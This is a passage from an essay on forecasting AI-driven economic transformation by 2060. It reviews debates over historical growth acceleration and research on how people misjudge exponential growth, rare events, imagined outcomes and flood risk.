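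The early data are an even bigger problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the figures behind a classic 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, which claimed that growth had long risen in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an ancient trend. A single jump in growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. If he is right, another acceleration would need a new cause, whereas Kremer's account would lead us to expect growth to keep accelerating.

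One commenter on the essay agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were very poor. A 50% error in the population figure for AD 1 could remove the apparent speed-up after that date. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate eras and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the figures are better. Another commenter leaned towards jumps between eras because he could name concrete events that might have caused them.

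Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, Kremer's value, when any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. He was open to the idea that growth comes in jumps, and even that they are all behind us, but he pointed out that jumps don't rule out an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson, who sees history as a series of growth eras, extrapolated from earlier transitions to predict another within about seventy years. The economy would then double every 7 to 16 days, according to the passage Vinding quotes. This forecast deserves little confidence because it is so precise and is based on so few transitions.

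Karnofsky's own verdict, in *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Davidson offers an explanation for why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. After about 1880, people in richer societies had fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could do research might restore the loop, because a growing economy could build more machines just as it once fed more people. If this is right, ancient growth rates matter less to a forecast than whether AI can replace workers and researchers. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson adds that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase. Those years are still some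 evidence against one, and they cover the period most like our own.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Vinding thinks there is a real chance that the world economy's growth rate has already peaked, though he does not call it the most likely case. He notes that the economy grew by about 6% a year around 1965 and about 3% a year by the time it had doubled three more times. In earlier history, that many doublings had almost always raised the growth rate. Someone in the 1960s who projected that decade's growth forward would have expected an economy more than twice the size of today's. Extrapolating from an unusual period can therefore make people expect too much change as well as too little.

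In his 2021 essay, Vinding adds that many machines are close to physical limits. Electric motors are already about 90% efficient, so they can't become ten times more efficient. This leaves little room for efficiency gains, but it doesn't limit what people might do with the motors. Vinding also wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, but companies have since gone far beyond that level.

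Progress also takes more and more research effort. *Making AI Inevitable* cites a 2020 paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", as evidence that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. The world would then have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at a constant rate. It can't keep doing that with human researchers, which is a good reason to expect a slowdown if AI remains a tool for them. If AI could replace them, the supply of researchers might grow fast enough to offset the decline in productivity.

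Gordon bases his forecast of slower growth on the United States. Output per hour of work grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, by 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and by 1.7% after that. He attributes the fast middle period largely to inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric light and the internal combustion engine. Many of the gains from these inventions could happen only once. He also expects rising inequality, the retirement of the baby boomers and weak school results to hold growth back.

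### American homes from 1870 to 1970

Gordon's account of the effects of those inventions is among the best evidence that daily life can change radically within a lifetime. In 1870, working-class Americans carried water indoors in pails, heated it over a fire and bathed in a tub in the kitchen, some of them once a month. More than half of men worked in farming. Even in 1880, no American household had electric wiring.

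By 1940, within the lifetime of a 70-year-old, nearly all urban American homes had electricity, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets and 56% had refrigerators. Cars spread even faster. Americans had registered 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million in 1930, or about nine for every ten households. Taking out a thirty-year loan to buy a livery stable in 1900 would have been a mistake, because cars were replacing horses before the loan was due. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 in 1870 to 72 in 1970.

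Retirement was one of the changes. In 1870 male heads of household worked until they died or became disabled, so the later life the 35-year-old considers normal would have seemed strange to most people then.

Change in the home has since been much slower. The economist Paul Krugman, reviewing Gordon's book in Business Standard, writes that a visitor from today would find a 1940s apartment basically functional, with plumbing, a gas range, electric light, a refrigerator and a telephone. The visitor would mainly miss television and the internet. By Gordon's account, the microwave oven is the only new kitchen appliance since 1970 to have had much effect. Cars do the same job as they did then, more safely and conveniently. Progress has been fast in entertainment, communication and computing, but Americans spent only about 7% of national output on these in 2014.

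None of the changes before 1970 involved anything close to explosive growth. Even in the best half-century, output per hour grew by less than 3% a year. Some of the greatest gains barely appear in such figures. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Gordon's book, GDP does not measure the fall in infant deaths, which owed much to running water and sewers. Daily life could therefore change greatly even under a growth forecast that looks normal.

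The historical record gives less support to the idea that people will stop working. Americans in 1970 lived in different homes and did different jobs from their great-grandparents, but most families still depended on someone's wages. Gordon is right that a country can install indoor plumbing only once, but that doesn't rule out other one-time changes, such as machines taking over most human work.

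### Slow factories and fast software

A technology can take so long to spread from invention into ordinary use that people live through the start of a transformation without feeling its effects. Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power plant in Manhattan in 1882, but electrified factories did not produce a surge in productivity until the early 1920s, a delay that the economic historian Paul David, whose work Gordon summarises, put at almost four decades. Engineers needed time to invent and perfect the machinery, and electricity had to become much cheaper. Someone in 1910 who judged electricity by the productivity figures would have thought it overrated.

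David made this comparison to explain computers. Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David in effect answered in 1990 that people should wait. From 1996 to 2004, US productivity grew at about double its earlier rate. But this surge lasted only eight years, while the one that began in the 1920s continued for decades, so a delay does not guarantee large gains.

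The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare it to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations take time to adapt.

AI could spread faster than electricity did, because much AI software reaches people through phones and computers they already have, whereas factories needed new wiring and machinery to use electricity. A new, highly automated part of the economy might also grow without waiting for older firms to reorganise. The commenter on Garfinkel's essay who defended continuous acceleration imagined such a sector doubling every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and about 10 a year or two later.

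Such a sector would be easy to miss at first. If it started at 0.1% of the economy and doubled every two years, it would initially add only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. About 13 years later it would reach a tenth of the economy and add about 4 points. It's uncertain whether any sector can keep doubling for that long, since it may depend on people or materials that it can't multiply as quickly. The 35-year-old can't conclude much from ordinary life still feeling the same, because early on it would probably feel that way whether or not the sector went on doubling.

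### Different readings of the same history

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI are largely disputes about history. They call people who think AI will transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Both camps have to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini don't think science can settle any of these questions.

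Their clearest example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who studies technological forecasting. Modis thinks competition and natural limits make growth follow an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies do this, but claims each new one takes over from the last, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

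It is hard to tell exponential growth from an S-curve using early data. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. A technology at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it still grows at 90% of that rate. A slowdown that small is very hard to detect in noisy data. By the time growth has visibly slowed, much of the change has already happened.

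Forecasters who expected growth to accelerate and those who expected it to level off have both made bad forecasts. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he said the forecast was only notional. In the United States, internet use has reached about 92% and is still rising.

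Fisher and Severini think transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument because they have to show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long-run history is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a strong objection to people like Kurzweil, who regard the outcome as inevitable, but a weaker one to someone who only thinks a transformation may happen. If the 35-year-old gives each of the three assumptions a two-in-three chance, taking the earlier ones as given, the chance that all three hold is 30%. Someone who gives one of them a one-in-ten chance and agrees about the other two gets less than 5%.

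## Experiments on projecting and imagining change

Someone who has settled on a likely growth rate still has to work out where it leads, and most people do this badly. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. They have also tested how people judge events they have rarely met, and how picturing an event affects how likely it seems. Some of their results help explain why the 35-year-old finds an ordinary 2060 easier to expect. Others suggest that the same person could expect too much change.

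### Guessing where a series will go

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that was 3 in 1970, then 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years, and asked for an intuitive guess at the 1979 figure. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five more years at that rate would take the index to about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants guessed less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

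Their guesses allowed for growth by a constant factor, but the factor was far too small. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a simple model of the error. If the true growth factor is eᵇ, people continue the series as though it were α × e^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1, so a person with a β of 0.2 would project growth of 22% a year instead of the true 172%. At that rate, the index would rise from 148 to only about 400 by 1979. Showing people more of the series did not improve their guesses.

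Not all of these guesses were mistakes. The answer of 22,000 is correct only if the index keeps multiplying by 2.7, and five numbers aren't enough to establish that it will. A fourth-degree polynomial fits all five exactly but reaches only 4,353 in 1979. Anyone who followed that curve would have been among the 90%. Someone who expected growth to slow to 70% a year, which seems sensible for pollution, would have been among the two-thirds. The results don't distinguish people who calculated badly from people who doubted that the pattern would last.

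Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, removed most of this ambiguity by stating the growth rate. They tested 227 people, nearly all of them university students outside science and mathematics, on 25 and 26 March 2020, during Switzerland's first wave of COVID-19. Participants read about a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. Some read that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that infections doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. Both groups also answered a version with slower growth. In a third question, they estimated how many infections the country would avoid if hand-washing and social distancing slowed the spread from the faster rate to the slower one.

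| Question | Correct answer | Median when told the growth rate | Median when told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days at 9% a day | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Infections after 30 days at 26% a day | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing from 26% to 9% | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

The median of 15,000 is much closer to what simple addition gives than to what compound growth gives. If the country added 26% of the original 974 infections every day, it would have about 8,600 after 30 days. Doubling times make the calculation easier, because 30 days contain ten three-day doublings, which multiply the starting number by 1,024. The median student in the doubling-time group gave an answer equivalent to about eight doublings, a quarter of the right number. With slower growth, that group's median was slightly too high.

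The students did worst on the question about slowing the spread, which is the one most like a choice between economic forecasts. Suppose the 35-year-old compares thirty years of growth at 2% a year with thirty years at 5.5%. The first multiplies the economy by 1.8 and the second by 5. Someone who added up the percentages would get 1.6 and 2.65, and would think the gap was about a third of its true size.

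### Whether a warning helps

Most of the students knew about the bias but still showed it. When Schonger and Sele asked them afterwards to guess how other participants had done, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that most had guessed too low. Yet 90% of the first group and 67% of the second had themselves guessed too low on the fast-growth question. The researchers compare this to an optical illusion, which still works on people who know about it.

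*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether a warning reduces people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Participants first estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In later experiments, telling people to avoid this bias raised their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing. So a warning can help when it comes before the estimate and concerns a particular quantity, but having heard of the bias doesn't guarantee that people have corrected for it.

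One reason is that people misjudge their own accuracy. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), participants greatly overestimated how accurate their answers were. Cordes and his colleagues distinguish arithmetic errors, which a pocket calculator would fix, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how the growth works. The amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would have improved their answers.

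Changing the question often works better than warning people. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people extend a falling series much more accurately than a rising one. A demographer could therefore show how much land is left per person instead of how many people live on each square mile. Asking about time can also help. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier analysis of the Swiss data, Schonger and Sele report that the median student correctly judged the benefit of slowing the disease when asked how much time the country would gain. The country would reach a million infections in 30 days at 26% daily growth and in about 80 days at 9%, a gain of about 50 days. For economic growth, a forecaster could ask how long output would take to grow tenfold, which is 116 years at 2% annual growth and a little under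 nine years at 30%.

### When expecting a slowdown is right

An epidemic can't grow by 26% a day for long. At that rate, 974 infections would grow to include everyone in Switzerland in about 40 days and everyone on Earth in about 70. Schonger and Sele note that an S-curve may describe such growth better in the long run. People who have seen many trends flatten out may have learned to expect it. If so, they will project slowing growth even when nobody has mentioned a limit. In 1960, expecting growth to slow would have produced a better population forecast than von Foerster's formula did.

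A limit on growth does not justify the answers in the Swiss experiment. If infections followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 9 million, roughly the Swiss population, there would still be about 900,000 after 30 days. That is a tenth fewer than without the ceiling, whereas the median answer in the growth-rate group was too low by more than 98%. Forecasters who want to allow for a slowdown therefore need to say what will cause it and roughly when, because otherwise a calculation error can easily be mistaken for caution.

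How much the bias matters also depends on the growth rate. At 2% a year for thirty years, the 35-year-old could plan an ordinary retirement using either the simple sum or the compounded figure. At 30% a year, adding the percentages gives an economy 10 times its present size, while compounding gives about 2,600 times. Someone who believed in 30% growth but added the percentages would expect too small a transformation, but even a tenfold increase would mean an enormous change in how people live. Bad arithmetic alone therefore can't explain why they would expect an ordinary 2060.

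The bias is more likely to mislead people early on, while the growing quantity is still small. In the earlier example, an automated sector grows to a tenth of the economy in about 13 years. Someone who extended the first year's increase in a straight line would expect the sector to reach only about 0.65% of the economy by then, too small a share for most people to care about. Schonger and Sele think many people miss exponential growth in its early stages because they believe it is always fast.

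People who learn to distrust straight-line thinking can make the opposite mistake and start seeing exponential growth everywhere. The Swiss experiment had a correct answer because the growth rate was fixed for thirty days, but nobody can guarantee how fast AI-driven industry will grow over thirty years.

### Learning the odds from a few draws

People judge many risks without being told the odds, relying on what has happened to them and to people around them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues studied this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some participants read descriptions of two gambles and chose one. Others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed an outcome drawn from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

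In one problem, people could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The difference was similar when the rare outcome was missing out on a prize. An 80% chance of winning 4 points was preferred to a certain 3 by 36% of the people who read the odds and 88% of those who learned by pressing buttons. In both cases, the people who learned from experience gave the unlikely bad result too little weight.

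Part of the explanation is that many of them had never seen it. The typical participant pressed about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times for each button. Seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time. For a 2% event, the chance that a single draw misses it is 0.98, so the chance that 20 draws in a row all miss it is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Two-thirds of the people who draw 20 times will therefore never see the event. About 27% will see it once and, if they trust their sample, put its chance at 5%. The remaining 6% will see it at least twice and overestimate its chance by even more. The average estimate is exactly 2%, because the few large overestimates balance the many zeros. But most people will think the event never happens, even though each has reported their own experience accurately.

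The psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error explains most of the difference between the two groups. If so, people were using the evidence they had sensibly, and a larger sample or better information about the odds would correct the error. Later researchers have found that people also give recent draws more weight than early ones, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

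Thirty-five years is also a small sample. If some kind of upheaval in ordinary life had a 1% chance of happening each year, a 35-year-old would have a 70% chance of never having seen one. The laboratory participants drew separate samples, so they could have learned a lot by comparing them. But people of the same age in the same country have lived through the same years. If a 35-year-old has missed an event, most friends and colleagues of that age have too, so asking them adds almost nothing. Asking someone born in 1930, or reading about American homes in 1900, adds more.

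Still, 35 years without an upheaval is evidence, because if upheavals happened every decade, one would almost certainly have occurred in that time. It justifies a lower probability of upheaval, but not zero.

The same research also suggests how people could give a transformation too much weight. In choices like these, people tend to overweight a small probability when they read about it in a description, and essays about superintelligence are also descriptions. The same person can treat the transformation as nearly impossible when judging by the last few decades, and as more pressing than its probability justifies just after reading an argument for it.

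### Picturing an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an outcome makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In another experiment, people imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. Those who imagined a good season thought the team was more likely to play in a major end-of-season game. Imagining an outcome gave people no new information about it, so the change in their estimates was an error.

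Carroll explained the result by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If so, failing to picture something should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues found this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). They told students about an invented illness said to be spreading on campus. Some read that it had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it had vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms were vague, trying to imagine the illness made students think they were less likely to catch it.

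This is the closest experimental parallel to the 35-year-old's difficulty with 2060. Daily life in a world where machines do nearly all the work is hard to picture, like the inflamed liver, because most people have nothing to build the picture from. Trying hard and failing may leave them more doubtful. A good novel or film may have the opposite effect, because it supplies a picture they could not have produced themselves. They learn nothing about how fast AI is improving in either case.

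The experiments don't establish how strong either effect would be for events decades away. People have seen elections, football seasons and infections before, and a few minutes of imagining may influence a forecast less than years of thinking about the subject does.

### Adding up the parts

A description can also raise a probability by going into detail. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler (1994) built a theory around this in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and a person's probability for A as opposed to B is:

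P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for A. Unpacking a description, by naming the possibilities it already covers, tends to increase its support even though the description is logically unchanged, because people think of cases they would otherwise have overlooked or discounted.

In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a whole and 53% when the parts were added up. All the separate estimates together came to 126%. The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so breaking up the categories moved the estimate for natural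 causes closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural causes further away.

Forecasts of radical change are easy to unpack into specific routes. Suppose someone's support for transformation by 2060 is 30 and their support for continuity is 70, so their credence in transformation is 30%. If an essay describes several routes to transformation, through automated research, cheap robots and new medicine, and raises the support for it to 45, the credence becomes 45/115, or 39%. If an essay instead lists reasons for continuity, such as shortages of electricity, strict regulation, a war over chip factories or customers who prefer human workers, and raises the support for continuity to 105, the credence falls to 30/135, or 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same person's credence could move between 22% and 39% depending on which side was described in more detail.

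If a list contains something the reader had never thought of, their credence should change. One check is to unpack both views equally and make the probabilities add up to 100%. This prevents the 126% problem but doesn't determine how to divide the 100%. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasters, has also found that working through detailed scenarios can inflate the probabilities people assign to them.

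Earlier experiments on exponential growth suggest that people expect too little change, while the imagination experiments show that they can easily come to expect too much. Which error is larger in practice probably depends on what a person has been reading. Someone who has only thought of 2060 as the year their pension starts can imagine in detail a future much like the present, but has no picture of a transformed one. The reverse may be true of an AI researcher who discusses automated laboratories every day.

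### Near and far thinking

The more ambitious construal level theory proposes that distance itself leads people to picture events more abstractly, whether the distance is in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. The theory predicts that a year ahead, a guest will think about well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other, but that the day before, the guest will think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

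The economist Robin Hanson took up the theory on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and called the two styles "near" and "far" thinking. In his account, near thinking is detailed and practical, while far thinking is simple, idealistic and overconfident. He also suggested that people use far thinking largely to present themselves well and near thinking to decide what to do. If he is right, this explains the 35-year-old's behaviour, because a person can use far thinking to accept the end of human work in general terms at a dinner party and near thinking to decide on a monthly pension payment.

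This explanation fits the behaviour well, but it depends on distance having such an effect, and the best recent evidence for that is weak. Calderon and colleagues reran the basic experiments in 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, with 11,775 participants. To test distance in time, they repeated an experiment from 1998. Participants imagined doing 19 activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For brushing one's teeth, the choice was between moving a brush around in the mouth and preventing tooth decay.

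The original experiment found an effect of d = 0.92 and the replication found d = 0.08, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. With the original effect, a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time. With the replication's effect, this would happen about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the replication, people who thought about next year chose the abstract description an average of 9.41 times out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who thought about tomorrow.

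Distance in space and in likelihood had effects of 0.04 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had an effect of −0.27, opposite to the prediction. This came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract options sounded more flattering, so people chose them for a close acquaintance. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

Such small effects also cast doubt on the older findings. An experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the typical experiment in this field had 70. Small experiments can find an effect that size only by luck, or because journals publish the successes and ignore the failures. In a separate project, which appeared in the conference programme of SIPS (2025), a society for improving psychological research, researchers reran 20 published studies of the theory with 6,513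 participants in total, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory dispute the larger replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, argues that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they read, some translations changed the meaning, and the changes in distance were confusing or weak. It also reports that distance in time did make people think more abstractly, both in a reanalysis of some of the data and in a new experiment.

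Inattention does not explain much of the result. About 17% of participants failed a check that they had understood the task, and when Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the effect of time was still 0.08. Problems with the translation and weak instructions are harder to rule out. Distance in time may well have some effect, since even the replication found a slight one in the predicted direction, and the commentary supports it. But nobody has shown that the effect is large or reliable enough to explain how people plan their lives.

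Hanson's two words can still describe someone who talks about 2060 in grand terms but makes only modest plans for it. They don't explain why people do this, and the theory behind them can't support a claim that thinking about the distant future is generally less accurate. The 35-year-old's behavior also has simpler possible explanations. One is that a pension provider asks for a payment every month, while nobody asks the 35-year-old to do anything about the expected transformation.

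### From short tasks to 2060

Researchers could calculate how far off the Swiss students were and compare the Stanford students' answers with mortality statistics. Hertwig's team had set the odds themselves. No such benchmark exists for the probability that machines will do most human work by 2060. If someone estimates it at 5%, a psychologist can check whether the answer changes with the wording of the question, but not whether 5% is too low.

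Most of these tasks also took a few minutes and concerned familiar things. Many of the participants were students, and participants were told to answer by intuition in several experiments. A budget office uses spreadsheets, so it will not confuse 15,000 with a million, and the 35-year-old can quickly correct the arithmetic error with a compound-interest calculator. Conceptual errors are harder to correct, and the most important one may be entering the wrong growth rate. A calculator can compound either 2% or 30%, and none of these experiments tested how people choose between the two when the higher rate has never happened before.

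## How people respond to hazards outside their experience

People who live beside rivers have to decide whether to protect their houses with a wall, buy insurance or move away, without knowing whether a flood bigger than any they remember will come within thirty years.

### The floods people had seen

The geographer Robert Kates studied these decisions for *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962). He worked mainly in LaFollette, a small town in Tennessee where Big Creek had flooded in 1950. He used a 16-page questionnaire to survey householders, landlords and business owners with property on the flood plain, and compared LaFollette with five other towns.

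Most of the people Kates interviewed in LaFollette saw the 1950 flood as one of a series rather than a freak, although some believed that dredging the creek had ended the danger. But they found it hard to imagine a bigger flood. "Men on flood plains appear very much to be prisoners of their experience", Kates wrote, in a passage that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein quote in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*. He thought that recent floods set an upper limit on the losses people believed they should worry about. Neither education nor how long people had been there made a clear difference to whether they expected more floods.

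The worst flood a person remembers is a poor upper limit on the floods they may yet see. Someone might have lived by a river for 35 years and plan to stay for another 30. If all 65 years are alike, the biggest flood is equally likely to come in any of them. The chance that it is still to come is therefore 30/65, or 46%, even without any change in the river or climate.

People did prepare for the kinds of floods they had experienced. In Aurora, Indiana, and Darlington, Wisconsin, most people felt sure there would be more floods. Aurora's residents had pumps and a routine for moving their belongings to higher floors, and Darlington had its own warning system. In Desert Hot Springs, California, and Watkins Glen, New York, people thought another flood was unlikely and had done little or nothing to prepare.

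Precautions also lapsed. Several business owners in LaFollette stocked up on sandbags straight after the flood. They later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interviews they weren't sure where the bags were. Travis retells this story in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)* and adds that the experts also had trouble estimating the risk. One engineering estimate of the flood to expect once in 1,000 years on Big Creek was about one and a half times another source's estimate of the maximum probable flood, so residents had no agreed figure to plan around.

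Flood defences could make flood losses worse. The US government had spent more than $10 billion on them since 1936, yet average yearly losses kept rising. In 1972, flooding from Hurricane Agnes did over $3 billion of damage in a part of Pennsylvania with 66 dams. Slovic and colleagues suggest that dams make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. A dam that stops every small flood also prevents residents from getting the experience that kept the people of Aurora prepared.

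### Insurance that few people wanted

Economists expected people to be keen to insure against rare disasters. Their standard theory holds that a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, write in this form:

EU(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × U(Xᵢ)

A is an action, such as buying insurance. P(Eᵢ) is the probability of each event that might follow, and U(Xᵢ) is how much the person values the result. The expected utility is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability.

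Suppose a homeowner has $200,000, including the house, and faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost $150,000. The average loss is $1,500 a year. In a common version of the theory, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so this homeowner should be willing to pay up to about $2,750 a year for full cover. With a 50% chance of losing $3,000 instead, the average loss would be the same, but the homeowner should pay at most about $1,506. Insurance is therefore worth much more than the average loss only when it protects against ruin.

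The US government began to offer subsidised flood insurance in 1969, but most homeowners did not buy it. To find out why, the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California (Kunreuther, Ginsberg et al., *Disaster Insurance Protection*, 1978). They held the interviews in the spring and summer of 1974, two years after Hurricane Agnes and three years after an earthquake in the San Fernando Valley. About half of the interviewees had insurance, so the researchers could compare buyers with non-buyers, but the survey gives no estimate of how common insurance was.

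Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report that many homeowners did not know they could buy insurance or misunderstood its terms. Many also had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. Those who had definite figures in mind often made choices that the theory would not have predicted from those figures. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid, which counts against the popular explanation that people relied on the government to rescue them.

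Knowing someone who had bought a policy made a homeowner more likely to have one. The timing of purchases also follows experience. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that flood insurance sales in American communities jump in the year after a flood, then return to their old level. Sales also rise, by about a third as much, in places that stayed dry but share a television market with flooded ones. Kunreuther and two colleagues reported in 2012 that the typical policyholder kept flood insurance for only two to four years.

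A survey can't easily show whether people don't know the odds or don't care about them, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they told subjects the odds. Subjects could insure against losses of various sizes and probabilities, at fair, subsidised or commercial prices. In one version, subjects spent five hours running an imaginary farm on a computer, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance, and were paid according to their results. Subjects consistently preferred to insure against likely small losses and tended to turn down insurance against unlikely large ones, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

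Kunreuther and Slovic give two reasons why people fail to insure against unlikely disasters. People treated insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out seemed a waste of money. They also had a "finite reservoir of concern", so they couldn't worry about every remote danger and ignored the least likely ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote the foreword to the book by Kunreuther and colleagues, admitted that the failure of the flood-insurance market surprised him even though he already doubted that markets always work. He suggested that people might be saving themselves the effort of monitoring things that hardly ever happen.

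Giving little attention to one unlikely hazard is reasonable, but doing the same for many can be a mistake. If someone faces 100 unrelated hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens that year is nearly 10%.

One remedy that worked in the laboratory was to have people consider a longer period. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, and a 26% chance over a thirty-year mortgage. Conversely, the 35-year-old's 30% credence that machines will do most human work by 2060 comes to about 1% a year, if the chance is the same every year. Someone who asks each January whether it will happen that year can reasonably answer "almost certainly not" every time, and so never plan for the 30% chance.

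In 1973 Congress began requiring homeowners in flood-prone areas to buy flood insurance if they wanted a federally backed mortgage, instead of waiting for them to change their thinking.

### When rare dangers loom too large

*Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, a study of flood-plain residents in New York City, notes that earlier research generally found that people overestimate the probability of rare events. This seems to contradict the insurance experiments, but people can overestimate a probability when asked for it and still not act on the danger.

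News coverage is part of the reason people misjudge how many deaths different hazards cause. Slovic and his colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, and they especially overestimated dramatic causes such as homicide and natural disasters. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

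People tend to overlook dangers they have never heard described. In another experiment, Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People judged the diagram to be about as complete with half of the causes deleted as with all of them included. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did hardly any better. Similarly, someone who has seen several films about murderous robots may worry about them but never consider, say, a long fall in wages.

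### Escaping by luck

A danger can also seem smaller to people who have already come through it unharmed. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin studied this in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). They define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Their participants imagined facing a hurricane and decided whether to buy flood insurance or, in a second study, whether to evacuate. Those who read that earlier storms had, by luck, done no damage were less likely to protect themselves. This was true both of the general public and of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

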